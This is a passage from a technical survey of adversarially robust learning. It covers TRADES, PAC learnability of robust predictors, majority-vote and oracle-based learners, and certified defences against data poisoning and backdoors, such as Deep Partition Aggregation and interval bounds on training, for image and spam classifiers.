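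The evidence that attackers should avoid cross-entropy is stronger, though not uniform. On the best PGD-trained checkpoint, 10-step PGD left 46.7% of images correctly classified, 40-step PGD left 45.9%, and 10-step BETA left 43.6%. On the final checkpoint, 40-step PGD was slightly stronger than BETA, leaving 39.5% correct compared with 40.2%. On nine leading RobustBench models, BETA's accuracy estimates were within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's, but BETA never beat an existing attack that also targets each wrong class. BETA is best seen as a clear explanation of why such attacks work well.

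### TRADES

TRADES, another popular training method, searches for attacks without using the label. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), where they split worst-case errors into two groups. The natural error counts inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. The boundary error counts inputs that it gets right but whose prediction some permitted change can flip. Every worst-case error belongs to exactly one group, so the adversarial risk is the sum of the natural and boundary errors.

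TRADES puts a smooth upper bound on each part. With two classes, a change flips the prediction only if the scores $f(x)$ and $f(z)$ have opposite signs or one of them is 0, so that $f(x)f(z) \leq 0$. This gives a bound of the form

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) - R^*_{\text{clean}} \;\leq\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \frac{1}{\phi(0)}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z \in U(x)} \phi\big(f(x)f(z)/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

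Here $R_\phi$ is the ordinary surrogate risk, stars mark lowest possible values, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess surrogate risk into excess error, as it does in the theory without attackers.

The left-hand side compares the classifier's adversarial risk with the lowest *ordinary* error, whereas a consistency result would compare it with the lowest adversarial risk. On the interval, the lowest ordinary error is 0 and the lowest adversarial risk is 0.1, so the right-hand side is at least 0.1 for every classifier. A small right-hand side proves that the classifier is robust. But when the attacker can make the classes overlap, minimising the right-hand side is not guaranteed to reach the lowest adversarial risk.

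For several classes, TRADES replaces the product of scores with a comparison of predicted probabilities. As *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes it, the attacker takes a few gradient steps to maximise the KL divergence between the predictions at $x$ and $z$. The training loss is the ordinary loss at $x$ plus a multiple of that divergence. The divergence is a smooth analogue of the prediction-change definition of error, and it is also zero for a constant classifier, so TRADES needs the ordinary loss to rule such classifiers out.

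This version has a mismatch of its own, even with two classes. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.6 at $x$. One permitted change lowers this to 0.45, which is an error, and another raises it to 0.95. The divergence is about 0.05 for the harmful change and 0.56 for the harmless one. (Swapping the two predictions in the formula gives 0.05 and 0.33.) An attacker who maximises the divergence therefore picks the harmless change, which makes the model more confident of the right answer. The product of scores in the original bound avoids this problem because it is smallest where the score is furthest on the wrong side.

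TRADES has still done well in practice, winning the final round of the 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge. In Robey and colleagues' tests, its best checkpoint reached 43.3% accuracy under APGD, about a percentage point below PGD training. Zhong reports that smooth adversarial losses with $\mathcal{H}$-consistency guarantees beat TRADES on both clean and robust accuracy in every setting tested, which suggests that the choice of surrogate can matter outside constructed examples.

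## Learning a robust predictor from finite data

Suppose a learner could minimise the worst-case 0-1 error directly, with no surrogate loss and an exact inner maximisation. It would still see only a finite sample. From $m$ examples drawn independently from $\mathcal{D}$, it can compute the share on which some permitted attack succeeds,

$$\hat{R}_U(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max_{z \in U(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(z) \neq y_i],$$

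and hope that this is close to the adversarial risk $R_U(f)$. Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) outputs the member of the hypothesis class with the lowest $\hat{R}_U$, and adversarial training is a rough approximation to it. Without an attacker, the same rule succeeds whenever learning is possible at all. With an attacker, it can fail on any amount of data, as Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed.

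### What a learner has to achieve

A learner $A$ robustly PAC learns a class $\mathcal{H}$ if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, some sample size works for every distribution. "Works" means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample $S$,

$$R_U(A(S)) \;\leq\; \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_U(h) + \varepsilon.$$

This is the agnostic version, which doesn't assume that the class contains a good predictor. The realizable version covers only distributions for which some member of the class has an adversarial risk of 0, so the learner's adversarial risk must be at most $\varepsilon$. (Here $\varepsilon$ is an error tolerance, not the attacker's budget.) A proper learner must output a member of $\mathcal{H}$, while an improper learner may output any predictor, though its risk is still compared with that of the best member of $\mathcal{H}$.

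In ordinary learning, a class of classifiers is learnable exactly when its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite. A class shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, classifiers on a line that label points +1 to the right of some threshold and −1 to the left have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points +1 and the right one −1. When the VC dimension is finite, the sample error of every member is close to its true error once the sample is large enough, so picking the member with the lowest sample error is safe.

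An attacker changes which functions have to behave this way. For each predictor $h$, the relevant function is 1 on an example if some permitted attack makes $h$ wrong there, and 0 otherwise. If the class of these functions has a finite VC dimension, robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) works, with a sample size proportional to that dimension. But that dimension can be far larger than the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$.

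### Two points and four predictors

Montasser and colleagues' construction is easy to build for two points. The points are at 0 and 10 on a line, both are labeled +1, and the attacker can move an input by up to 1. The class has four predictors, which output +1 everywhere except at the places listed.

| Predictor | Answers −1 at | Worst-case error at 0 | Worst-case error at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_{00}$ | Nowhere | 0 | 0 |
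| $h_{10}$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| $h_{01}$ | 10.5 | 0 | 1 |
| $h_{11}$ | 0.7 and 10.7 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns contain all four patterns of zeros and ones, so the worst-case errors shatter the two points. The predictors themselves can't shatter any two points, so their VC dimension is at most 1. Shattering two points would require one predictor that outputs −1 at both and another that outputs −1 only at the first, but no two predictors in this class output −1 at the same point.

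The same construction works for any number of points. With 100 points and $2^{100}$ predictors, no two of which share an error, the VC dimension is still at most 1, but the worst-case errors shatter all 100 points. Every predictor is right on every unaltered point, so they all have the same ordinary error.

### Why proper learners can fail

Now suppose there are three points and three predictors, and the only error $h_i$ makes is close to the point $x_i$. The data come from only two of the points, in equal shares, and the learner sees one example. If that example is $x_1$, the learner can reject $h_1$ but can't tell whether $h_2$ or $h_3$ is better. One of them has an adversarial risk of 0 and the other has a risk of 1/2, so a random guess between them has an expected risk of 1/4.

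For a sample of $m$ examples, Montasser and colleagues use $3m$ points and keep only the predictors that are vulnerable at exactly $m$ of them. The data are uniform over $2m$ of these points, so the predictor vulnerable only at the other $m$ is fully robust. The sample leaves at least half of the $2m$ points unseen, and the learner can't distinguish them from the $m$ points that never occur. Averaged over the possible distributions, any proper learner again has an expected risk of at least 1/4. Since the risk can't exceed 1, it is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

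A proper learner would succeed on this class with a larger sample. Montasser and colleagues therefore combine one such construction for every $m$ into a single class, and make the predictors built for one sample size wrong on the points built for all the others. The combined class still has VC dimension at most 1. For every sample size, there is a distribution on which a proper learner has at least a 1/7 chance of returning a predictor with risk above 1/8, although some member of the class has a risk of 0.

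In the three-point example, at most one of the three predictors outputs −1 at any input, so their majority vote is +1 everywhere and no attack succeeds. The vote isn't a member of the class, so only an improper learner can use it.

### Learning by majority vote

Montasser and colleagues prove that voting works in general. Every class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable by an improper learner, for every perturbation set. In the realizable case their algorithm does the following:

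1. Run RERM on every small subset of the training sample, where "small" means a constant times the VC dimension. This gives a finite pool of predictors.
2. List all the permitted versions of every training input, each with its original label. If the predictors in the pool all treat two versions alike, keep only one, so that the list is finite even when $U(x)$ is not.
3. Run boosting on the list. Each round picks a predictor from the pool whose weighted error is below 1/3, then shifts weight to the versions it got wrong. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen predictors are right on every version.
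4. Draw a small random selection of the chosen predictors that still has a correct majority everywhere on the list, and output their vote.

The vote makes no worst-case errors on the sample. It carries over to the population because a small number $k$ of training examples determines it completely, namely those in the subsets behind the selected predictors. There are at most $m^k$ ways to choose these examples, and the rest of the sample acts as a test set. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

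$$R_U(\text{vote}) \;\leq\; \frac{k \ln m + \ln(1/\delta)}{m - k}.$$

With $k = 100$, $m = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 9.3%. The number of permitted attacks doesn't appear in it.

$k$ grows as $d\,d^*$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $d^*$ is the dual VC dimension. The dual swaps the roles of inputs and predictors, so $d^*$ is the largest number of predictors that can produce every pattern of answers as the input varies. The sample size is therefore of order $d\,d^*/\varepsilon$, up to logarithms. For linear classifiers $d^*$ is proportional to $d$, but in general we know only that it is below $2^{d+1}$, so with $d = 10$ it could be as high as 2,047. In the agnostic case the sample size grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

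The computation is worse, because Step 1 makes on the order of $m^d$ calls to RERM, or about a billion for 1,000 examples and a VC dimension of 3. Montasser and colleagues concede that the rule might not be practical and suggest looking at bagging, which trains the same learner on many random samples of the data and takes a vote among the resulting predictors.

The exponential bound on the sample size stood until recently. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, achieved a linear dependence on $d$, but for an easier problem in which the learner is compared with predictors that must withstand a slightly larger perturbation set. Their learner's output is "almost proper", meaning it resembles some member of the class. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) reported a linear bound for the original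 problem, using the method that Montasser and colleagues had suggested. Hanneke and Shaeiri, whose improper learner needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning, point out that no learner can do better in general. Ordinary learning is the special case $U(x) = \{x\}$, so its lower bounds apply here.

A finite VC dimension isn't necessary, however. Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains every possible predictor, so its VC dimension is infinite. If the attacker may replace any input with any other, only the two constant predictors can be robust, and in the realizable case a single example is enough to choose between them. A full answer therefore depends on both $\mathcal{H}$ and $U$. Hanneke and Shaeiri credit work from 2022 with a learner that is optimal for each such pair.

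### What the learner has to know about the attack

The voting algorithm uses an explicit description of $U$, both to run RERM and to list the permitted versions. A defender may not have one, for example if $U(x)$ is every image that looks the same to a person. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study what a learner can achieve with weaker kinds of access to $U$. Their results depend on the Littlestone dimension $L$ of the class, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when inputs arrive one at a time and some member of the class labels them all correctly.

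For 1,024 thresholds on a line, $L$ is 10. The opponent keeps picking an input that splits the remaining thresholds in half and declares the learner's answer wrong. The VC dimension stays at 1 however many thresholds there are, but $L$ grows with the logarithm of their number and is infinite if the threshold can be any real number.

| Access to $U$ | What the learner can guarantee (realizable case) | Examples needed |
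|---|---|---|
| Full description | Adversarial risk at most $\varepsilon$ | Order $d/\varepsilon$ in the 2026 results |
| Perfect attack oracle | Adversarial risk at most $\varepsilon$ | Order $L/\varepsilon$ |
| Imperfect attack to practise on | Error at most $\varepsilon$ against that attack | Order $L\log L/\varepsilon$ |
| Contact with a live attacker | At most $L$ successful attacks in total | None in advance |

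A perfect attack oracle takes a predictor and an example, and either confirms that no permitted attack succeeds or returns one that does. A complete verifier could serve as this oracle, but PGD can't. Given such an oracle, a simple algorithm can learn a robust predictor by going through the training examples in turn. Whenever the oracle returns a successful attack, the algorithm passes the attacked input and its label to an online learner, which updates the predictor. The algorithm stops after a full pass with no successful attacks. Each update corresponds to one mistake by the online learner, so there are at most $L$ updates and about $mL$ oracle calls. A more elaborate version needs a number of examples that depends only on $d$ and $d^*$, but the number of oracle calls grows exponentially in both.

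No algorithm can remove the dependence on $L$ altogether. Let $T$ be the largest number of classifiers in the class that behave like thresholds on some sequence of points. Montasser and colleagues construct $T$ perturbation sets that are all consistent with the same clean data, so even a learner that knows $\mathcal{D}$ exactly must use the oracle to find out which set it faces. This takes at least $\tfrac12\log_2(T-1)$ calls, or about 5 for the 1,024 thresholds. Since $T$ is infinite whenever $L$ is, a class is learnable with only an oracle exactly when $L$ is finite. Thresholds on the real line, about the easiest class in ordinary learning, are therefore not learnable this way. This is partly an artefact of infinite precision, since a computer that stores thresholds in 32 bits has at most $2^{32}$ of them, and $L$ is then at most 32.

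If the learner has only an imperfect attack, it can keep a predictor until the attack makes it fail, then update it, and output the first predictor that survives enough attacks in a row. If $L = 10$, the learner goes through at most 11 predictors. A predictor that fails more than 1% of the time has less than a 0.5% chance of surviving 540 attacks in a row, so the chance that any such predictor among the 11 survives is below 5%. At most 5,940 examples are therefore enough for a 1% error rate with 95% confidence, but this error rate holds only against the attack used in training.

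The guarantee still holds when a live attacker changes tactics. The learner sees each attacked input, predicts its label, learns the true label and updates. At most $L$ attacks ever succeed, provided some member of the class is robust to all of them. For the 1,024 thresholds, the best possible limit is between 5 and 10. This would suit a spam filter whose users report what gets through, although the bound doesn't limit when attacks succeed, so a successful attack could come after years without one.

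The guarantees weaken when no member of the class is perfectly robust. With a perfect oracle, the simple approach guarantees an adversarial risk of at most twice the best in the class, plus $\varepsilon$. Montasser and colleagues can remove the factor of two, but their method may need a number of oracle calls exponential in the sample size. They leave this case open for imperfect and live attackers. They also knew of no formal guarantee for adversarial training, not even that a network trained against PGD will withstand PGD on new examples.

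### Building on an ordinary learner

A defender may already have a good learning program that does not account for attacks. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, shows how to build a robust learner by calling such a program as a black box. The method assumes that $U$ is known and finite and that some predictor in the class is perfectly robust.

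Their method uses boosting twice. The inner loop takes a small part of the training sample, lists every permitted version of its inputs, and calls the ordinary learner on weighted samples from the list until a vote is right on all of it. The outer loop uses these votes in place of RERM and boosts them over the permitted versions of the whole sample. The sample size doesn't depend on $|U|$, the largest number of permitted versions of any input. The number of calls to the ordinary learner is of order

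$$(\log m + \log|U|)^2 + \log(1/\delta).$$

For the earlier spam sender with a list of 1,000 words, the base-2 logarithm of $|U|$ is about 139. With 10,000 training messages, the squared term is about 23,000. A CIFAR-10 image under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions, because each of its 3,072 values can take 17 levels. The squared term is then about 158 million. These figures leave out constant factors and the problem of storing the list of permitted versions. To avoid storing that list, the learner needs a way to sample from $U(x)$ with the weights that boosting assigns.

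Some dependence on $|U|$ is unavoidable. Montasser and colleagues prove that for some perturbation sets, any method of this kind needs at least $\log|U|/\log(2/\varepsilon)$ calls to the ordinary learner, even when that learner's predictors have a VC dimension of 1. If the method has a perfect attack oracle but no description of $U$, it may need $|U|$ oracle calls, which is too many for both examples. An online learner that makes a limited number of mistakes avoids this, as in the oracle model above.

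Robust learning can still be hard to compute. Montasser and colleagues cite a proof by Bubeck and others that, under standard assumptions about computation, some problems are tractable without an attacker but intractable with one. The 2026 bounds on data don't contradict this, since a learner can have enough examples and still lack a fast way to use them.

### Asking for less than full robustness

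In the lower bound for proper learners, each predictor is wrong only at isolated points. An attacker who picked a perturbation at random would never hit one. This suggests counting an error only when a sizeable share of the perturbations causes it. Robey, Chamon, Pappas and Hassani proposed such a loss in 2022:

$$\mathbf{1}\Big[\Pr_{g \sim \mu}\big(f(g(x)) \neq y\big) > \rho\Big],$$

where $g$ is a random perturbation from a fixed distribution $\mu$ and $\rho$ is the share of failures that the defender tolerates.

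Proper learning can still fail. Raman, Subedi and Tewari prove in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that for every $\rho \in [0, 1)$, some class with VC dimension at most 1 has no proper learner for this loss. Their example uses an ordinary perturbation distribution, uniform over a norm ball. The proof follows the earlier one and ends with the same constants, 1/7 and 1/8, but the class is harder to construct. The earlier proof used isolated points, whereas each predictor now needs a region of errors that fills more than a fraction $\rho$ of the ball. Some of these regions must overlap, because a ball has room for fewer than $1/\rho$ separate ones, and the overlaps must not raise the VC dimension.

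The trouble is that the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at $\rho$, so a tiny change in the share of failures can flip it. Raman and colleagues show that if the loss changes gradually with that share, minimising it on the sample works for every class of finite VC dimension. One such loss is the share of failures divided by $\rho$ and capped at 1. The required sample size grows with the square of the loss's steepness, so halving $\rho$ means about four times as much data.

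The defender can also keep the jump in the loss and compare the learner with competitors held to a stricter standard. Suppose the learner's errors count only above $\rho$, while its competitors' errors count above some smaller $\rho^*$. A loss that rises linearly from 0 at $\rho^*$ to 1 at $\rho$ lies between the two. Because the sample average of this intermediate loss is reliable, the learner can minimise the stricter loss on the sample and get a guarantee on the looser one, without computing the intermediate loss.

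By the same argument, with enough data, RERM outputs a predictor whose $\rho$-tolerant error is at most $\varepsilon$ above the best adversarial risk in the class, for any distribution $\mu$ fixed in advance. The required sample size grows as $d/(\rho^2\varepsilon^2)$, up to logarithms, so lowering $\rho$ from 10% to 1% takes about 100 times as much data. A defender who minimises the worst-case error properly can thus count on robustness to most perturbations, even where worst-case robustness on the training data doesn't generalise.

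This is weak protection against a real attacker. If 1% of the permitted changes to an input fool the predictor, even an attacker who tries changes at random has a 95% chance of succeeding within 300 attempts. The guarantee is more useful against random disturbances such as sensor noise.

The tolerance relaxation used by Ashtiani and colleagues still takes the worst case but changes the size of the perturbation set. Raman and colleagues study a version in which RERM trains on a set $U$ but has to be robust only on a smaller set inside it. This works if, for any predictor, every error in the smaller set lies in a small ball of other errors within $U$. Linear classifiers meet this condition when the perturbation sets are norm balls. The errors at 0.5 and 10.5 in the two-point example violate it because they are isolated.

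The last relaxation lets the learner act after the attacker. In the transductive setting, the learner receives labelled training examples and the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs, both of which the attacker may already have altered, and has to label only that batch. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) gives a simple algorithm whose error grows only linearly with the VC dimension, though the guarantee is relative to a more restrictive notion of the best robust error. Without an attacker, transductive and inductive guarantees can be converted into each other, but the paper explains that this conversion fails under attack. The setting would suit a mail provider that can hold messages and classify them overnight, but not one that must fix its filter before senders respond.

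### What this means for neural networks

Proper learning has been shown to fail only for some classes and some distributions. Nobody has shown that it fails for a network architecture in actual use, and Montasser and colleagues listed this as an open question in 2019. Their class consists of predictors with isolated errors placed by hand, and a network's errors may be arranged very differently. So the theorem doesn't show that adversarial training must fail, but it does rule out any proof of success that relies only on a finite VC dimension.

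The impossibility result also requires infinitely many perturbations. When $U(x)$ is finite, RERM works with a sample size proportional to $d\log|U|$, and a proper learner sometimes can't avoid the factor of $\log|U|$. A digital image has finitely many permitted versions, so a proper learner can succeed in principle. But for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that factor is about 12,600 in base 2, so the guarantee is little help with only 50,000 training images.

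The positive results are hard to use for a different reason. A ReLU network of fixed shape has a finite VC dimension $d$, so the improper guarantees cover it. But for networks with millions of weights, $d$ is typically larger than the training set, and a sample-size bound of order $d/\varepsilon$ then guarantees nothing about the error rate. The guarantees also assume that the learner can compute worst-case 0-1 errors exactly, whereas real training uses a surrogate loss and a search that can miss the worst perturbation. Voting is the easiest part to use in practice, since anyone can train several networks and let them vote. The resulting predictor is itself a larger network, so whether it counts as improper depends on which architecture the defender uses as the benchmark.

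The gap that the theory allows also appears in experiments. Schmidt and others, cited by Montasser and colleagues, found in 2018 that adversarially trained networks can do much worse under attack on new images than on their training images, even when their ordinary errors on the two are similar. Schmidt and others also proved that the gap doesn't require an unusual hypothesis class. For two normally distributed classes in $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates, a constant number of examples can be enough for ordinary accuracy, while robust accuracy needs a number that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{d}/\log d$. This doesn't conflict with the 2026 bounds, which compare the hardest distributions with and without an attacker. On an easy distribution, ordinary learning can succeed with far less data than its worst case requires, but robust learning may not.

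## When the attacker changes the training data

All the guarantees so far assume that nobody has tampered with the training sample. That assumption may not hold for a spam filter, which retrains on mail that spammers wrote. In the SpamBayes attack described earlier, adding 101 messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless, and the attacker never had to edit a message at test time.

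To cover such attacks, the perturbation set has to contain datasets instead of inputs. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, measure tampering by the number of examples that appear in one dataset but not the other. With a budget of $\rho$, the set is

$$U_\rho(S) = \{S' : |S \setminus S'| + |S' \setminus S| \leq \rho\}.$$

Each insertion or deletion uses one unit of the budget. An edit uses two, since it deletes the old version of an example and inserts a new one. As before, $A(S)$ is the predictor learned from $S$. The prediction at $x$ is invariant when $A(S')(x) = A(S)(x)$ for every $S'$ in $U_\rho(S)$.

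The defender sees only the tampered dataset $S'$, not the clean dataset $S$. But if $S'$ is within $\rho$ changes of $S$, then $S$ is also within $\rho$ changes of $S'$. A defender who proves invariance over $U_\rho(S')$ therefore knows that $S$ would have led to the same answer.

### Why a low worst-case loss doesn't help

Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss on whatever examples it receives, including the attacker's. Suppose a learner receives ten inputs between −2 and −1 with label −1, and ten between 1 and 2 with label +1. It picks the threshold with the fewest worst-case errors when an attacker can move each input by 0.1. A threshold at 0 makes no errors on these data.

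Now the attacker inserts 11 inputs between 3 and 4 with label −1. The threshold at 0 is wrong on all 11, while a threshold at 5, which predicts −1 on all the data, is wrong on only the ten genuine positives, so the learner picks 5. Its predictions don't change under any permitted test-time attack, but they are wrong on every genuine positive input. The inner maximisation was exact, but it covered only changes to $x$, and the attacker changed the training set $S$.

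### Voting across partitions

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), Levine and Feizi's defence, limits how much of the final predictor any one training example can affect:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends only on that example, and use it to assign the example to one of $k$ partitions. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
2. Train a separate base classifier on each partition.
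3. Let the $k$ classifiers vote on each test input, and output the label with the most votes. If there is a tie, output the label with the lower number.

Inserting or deleting an example changes one partition, so it changes at most one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up shrinks the gap between them by two. If the winning label $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the prediction therefore survives any

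$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where the brackets mean rounding down.

With 100 partitions and a vote of 62 to 38, the gap is 24, so changing 12 votes produces a 50–50 tie. If the original winner has the lower number, it wins the tie, and the prediction tolerates 12 insertions or deletions. Otherwise it tolerates 11. The guarantee covers six edits in the first case and five in the second.

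The proof requires that an untouched partition always produces the same classifier. The hash therefore can't depend on other examples or on the size of the dataset. Training also has to be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort each partition and fix the random seed. Partitions can't share statistics either. Their starting code normalised images using constants computed from the whole training set, so one inserted image could have affected every classifier. They computed the constants separately for each partition instead.

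The certificate cannot exceed $k/2$, so a large guarantee requires many partitions, which leaves less data in each. The table shows this trade-off on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The last column gives the attack size at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions tolerated |
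|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | – |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

The MNIST result is remarkable because each of the 3,000 classifiers was trained on about 20 images. CIFAR-10 is harder, and the guarantee there is weak because it covers nine changes to a training set of 50,000 and the model misclassifies 30% of clean images. These figures are for an attacker who can choose a new tampered dataset for each test image. An attacker who must use one dataset for all of them may do less damage.

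Guarantees are much larger if the attacker can change labels but not images. Every base classifier can then learn features from all the images without using their labels, and changing a label affects only one partition. This version tolerates 645 changed labels on MNIST and 392 on CIFAR-10, where its clean accuracy is 89%. In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi separated 1s from 7s by grouping 13,007 images into two clusters and using the labels only to name the clusters. Accuracy was 95.5%, and every correct answer would stay correct even if 5,952 of the labels (45.8%) were changed.

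*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets better certificates by training several base classifiers on each example. Further gains may be small, because if a classifier needs $n$ examples to be accurate, $N$ examples fill only $N/n$ partitions, and the vote can tolerate at most about $N/(2n)$ changes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that DPA with the most data-efficient base learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its conjecture is true. For the SpamBayes attack, tolerating 101 insertions would take at least 202 partitions, each with about 50 messages.

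### Following the weights through training

DPA requires the defender to train in a particular way. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead analyse ordinary gradient training. For each weight, they compute an interval containing every value that training on any permitted dataset could produce. If the prediction at $x$ is the same for all weights in those intervals, no permitted tampering can change it.

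The method applies interval bounds, described earlier for a finished network, to the training process. The interval for each weight starts as a single point, the initial value. Then, for each batch of examples:

1. Bound each example's gradient over all the weights that are still possible.
2. For each weight, assume that the attacker tampers with the $n$ examples that can shift the gradient most.
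3. Update the lower end of the interval using the highest possible gradient and the upper end using the lowest.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and predicts $\theta$ for every input. Its loss is $\tfrac12(\theta - y)^2$, where $y$ is the label, so the gradient is $\theta - y$. Each batch has ten examples with $y = 1$, and the attacker may change one label per batch to any value from 0 to 2. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a step size of 0.5.

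In the first step, the nine untouched examples have gradient −1 and the tenth has a gradient between −2 and 0. The average is between −1.1 and −0.9, so $\theta$ ends up between 0.45 and 0.55. This is exactly the range the attacker can reach. In later steps the computed interval becomes too wide:

| Training steps | Width of computed interval | Width of true range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
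| 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 0.20 |

The bound is always valid, but it is useless after ten steps. The update combines the lowest possible weight with a gradient computed at the highest possible weight, although no single training run has both. With many weights, it also lets the attacker tamper with a different set of $n$ examples for each one. Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. Their guarantees are also weaker for multi-class classification than for regression or binary classification.

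The basic analysis covers an attacker who changes a limited number of examples by a limited amount. If the attacker can insert anything, a single example could have a very large gradient, so the defender has to clip each example's gradient to a maximum size. The budget $n$ applies to each batch, so it can't be compared directly with DPA's budget, which applies to the whole dataset.

Sosnin and colleagues also tested the method on fine-tuning, where only the last part of a network changes. In one experiment, they pretrained a classifier of retinal scans on trusted data, then added a new class of abnormal scans whose labels might be wrong. The attacker had to mislabel about 600 of the 3,000 new-class scans in each batch before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the pretrained model. In a comparison on MNIST with changed labels, the method never beat DPA, but DPA trained 3,000 models. The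 interval calculations usually took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. The attacker therefore acts twice, during training and at test time. If $V(x)$ contains every version of $x$ with a permitted trigger, the worst-case error on $m$ test examples is

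$$\max_{S' \in U(S)} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max_{z \in V(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[A(S')(z) \neq y_i\big].$$

Sosnin and colleagues can bound the effect of a backdoor attack by letting both the input and the weights vary within their intervals. They say partitioning methods cannot account for backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) says these methods protect against them, assuming the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

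The two claims concern different guarantees. When an input with a trigger arrives, DPA can certify that training on clean data would have led to the same answer for that input, so the backdoor fails if that answer is right. But DPA doesn't show in advance that every trigger in $V(x)$ will fail, which the formula requires. That requirement is hard to meet. In the retinal experiment, letting the attacker change each pixel by 0.009 at test time pushed the guaranteed accuracy below 50% even with no poisoning.

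Recent work on these certificates includes *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which treats poisoning, differential privacy and unlearning (removing the influence of particular examples from a model) in one framework. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) certifies robustness to backdoors using f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ.

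### Guaranteeing that the answer is right

A learner that ignores its training data and always answers "legitimate" is perfectly invariant to poisoning, but its answer is wrong whenever the input isn't legitimate. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that outputs a label $y$ together with a number $\eta$. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class and the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction $\eta$ of the training data.

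To label a test input, the learner finds the rule that best fits the training data among those in the class that answer "spam" on that input, then does the same for "legitimate". Suppose these two rules misclassify 4 and 51 of 1,000 training messages, respectively. The learner answers "spam" and guarantees that answer for $\eta = 5\%$, or up to 50 corrupted messages. If the attacker corrupted no more than that, the true rule misclassifies at most 50 messages. Every rule that answers "legitimate" misclassifies at least 51, so the true rule must answer "spam". If the two rules fit equally well, the learner gives no guarantee.

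Balcan and colleagues also prove that no other learner can give this kind of guarantee on more inputs. Suppose some rule disagrees with the true one at $x$, but on at most a fraction $2\eta$ of the training data. The attacker can relabel half of the training examples on which the two rules disagree. The resulting labels differ from those of either rule on at most a fraction $\eta$ of the data. Either rule could therefore be the true one, so no learner can guarantee a correct answer at $x$.

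The proportion of inputs that get a guarantee depends on the class of classifiers. For linear classifiers and inputs spread uniformly over a ball in $d$ dimensions, the proportion without one is at most about $\pi\sqrt{d}\,(2\eta + \epsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of the data the attacker corrupts and $\epsilon$ is a sampling error. If $\eta$ is 1%, $\epsilon$ is 0.1% and $d = 9$, over 80% of inputs get a guarantee, though this figure is calculated from the formula rather than measured in an experiment. The bound weakens quickly as the dimension grows, and with the same $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ it no longer guarantees anything by about 230 dimensions.

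A large neural network can often fit the whole training set perfectly whichever label it gives the test input, so the learner can't guarantee either label. The approach needs a class of rules large enough to contain the true rule but too small to fit arbitrary labels. When no rule in the class is perfect, Balcan and colleagues give a weaker guarantee, under which the learner can be confidently wrong only where every low-error rule in the class is wrong too.

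### Limits that apply to every learner

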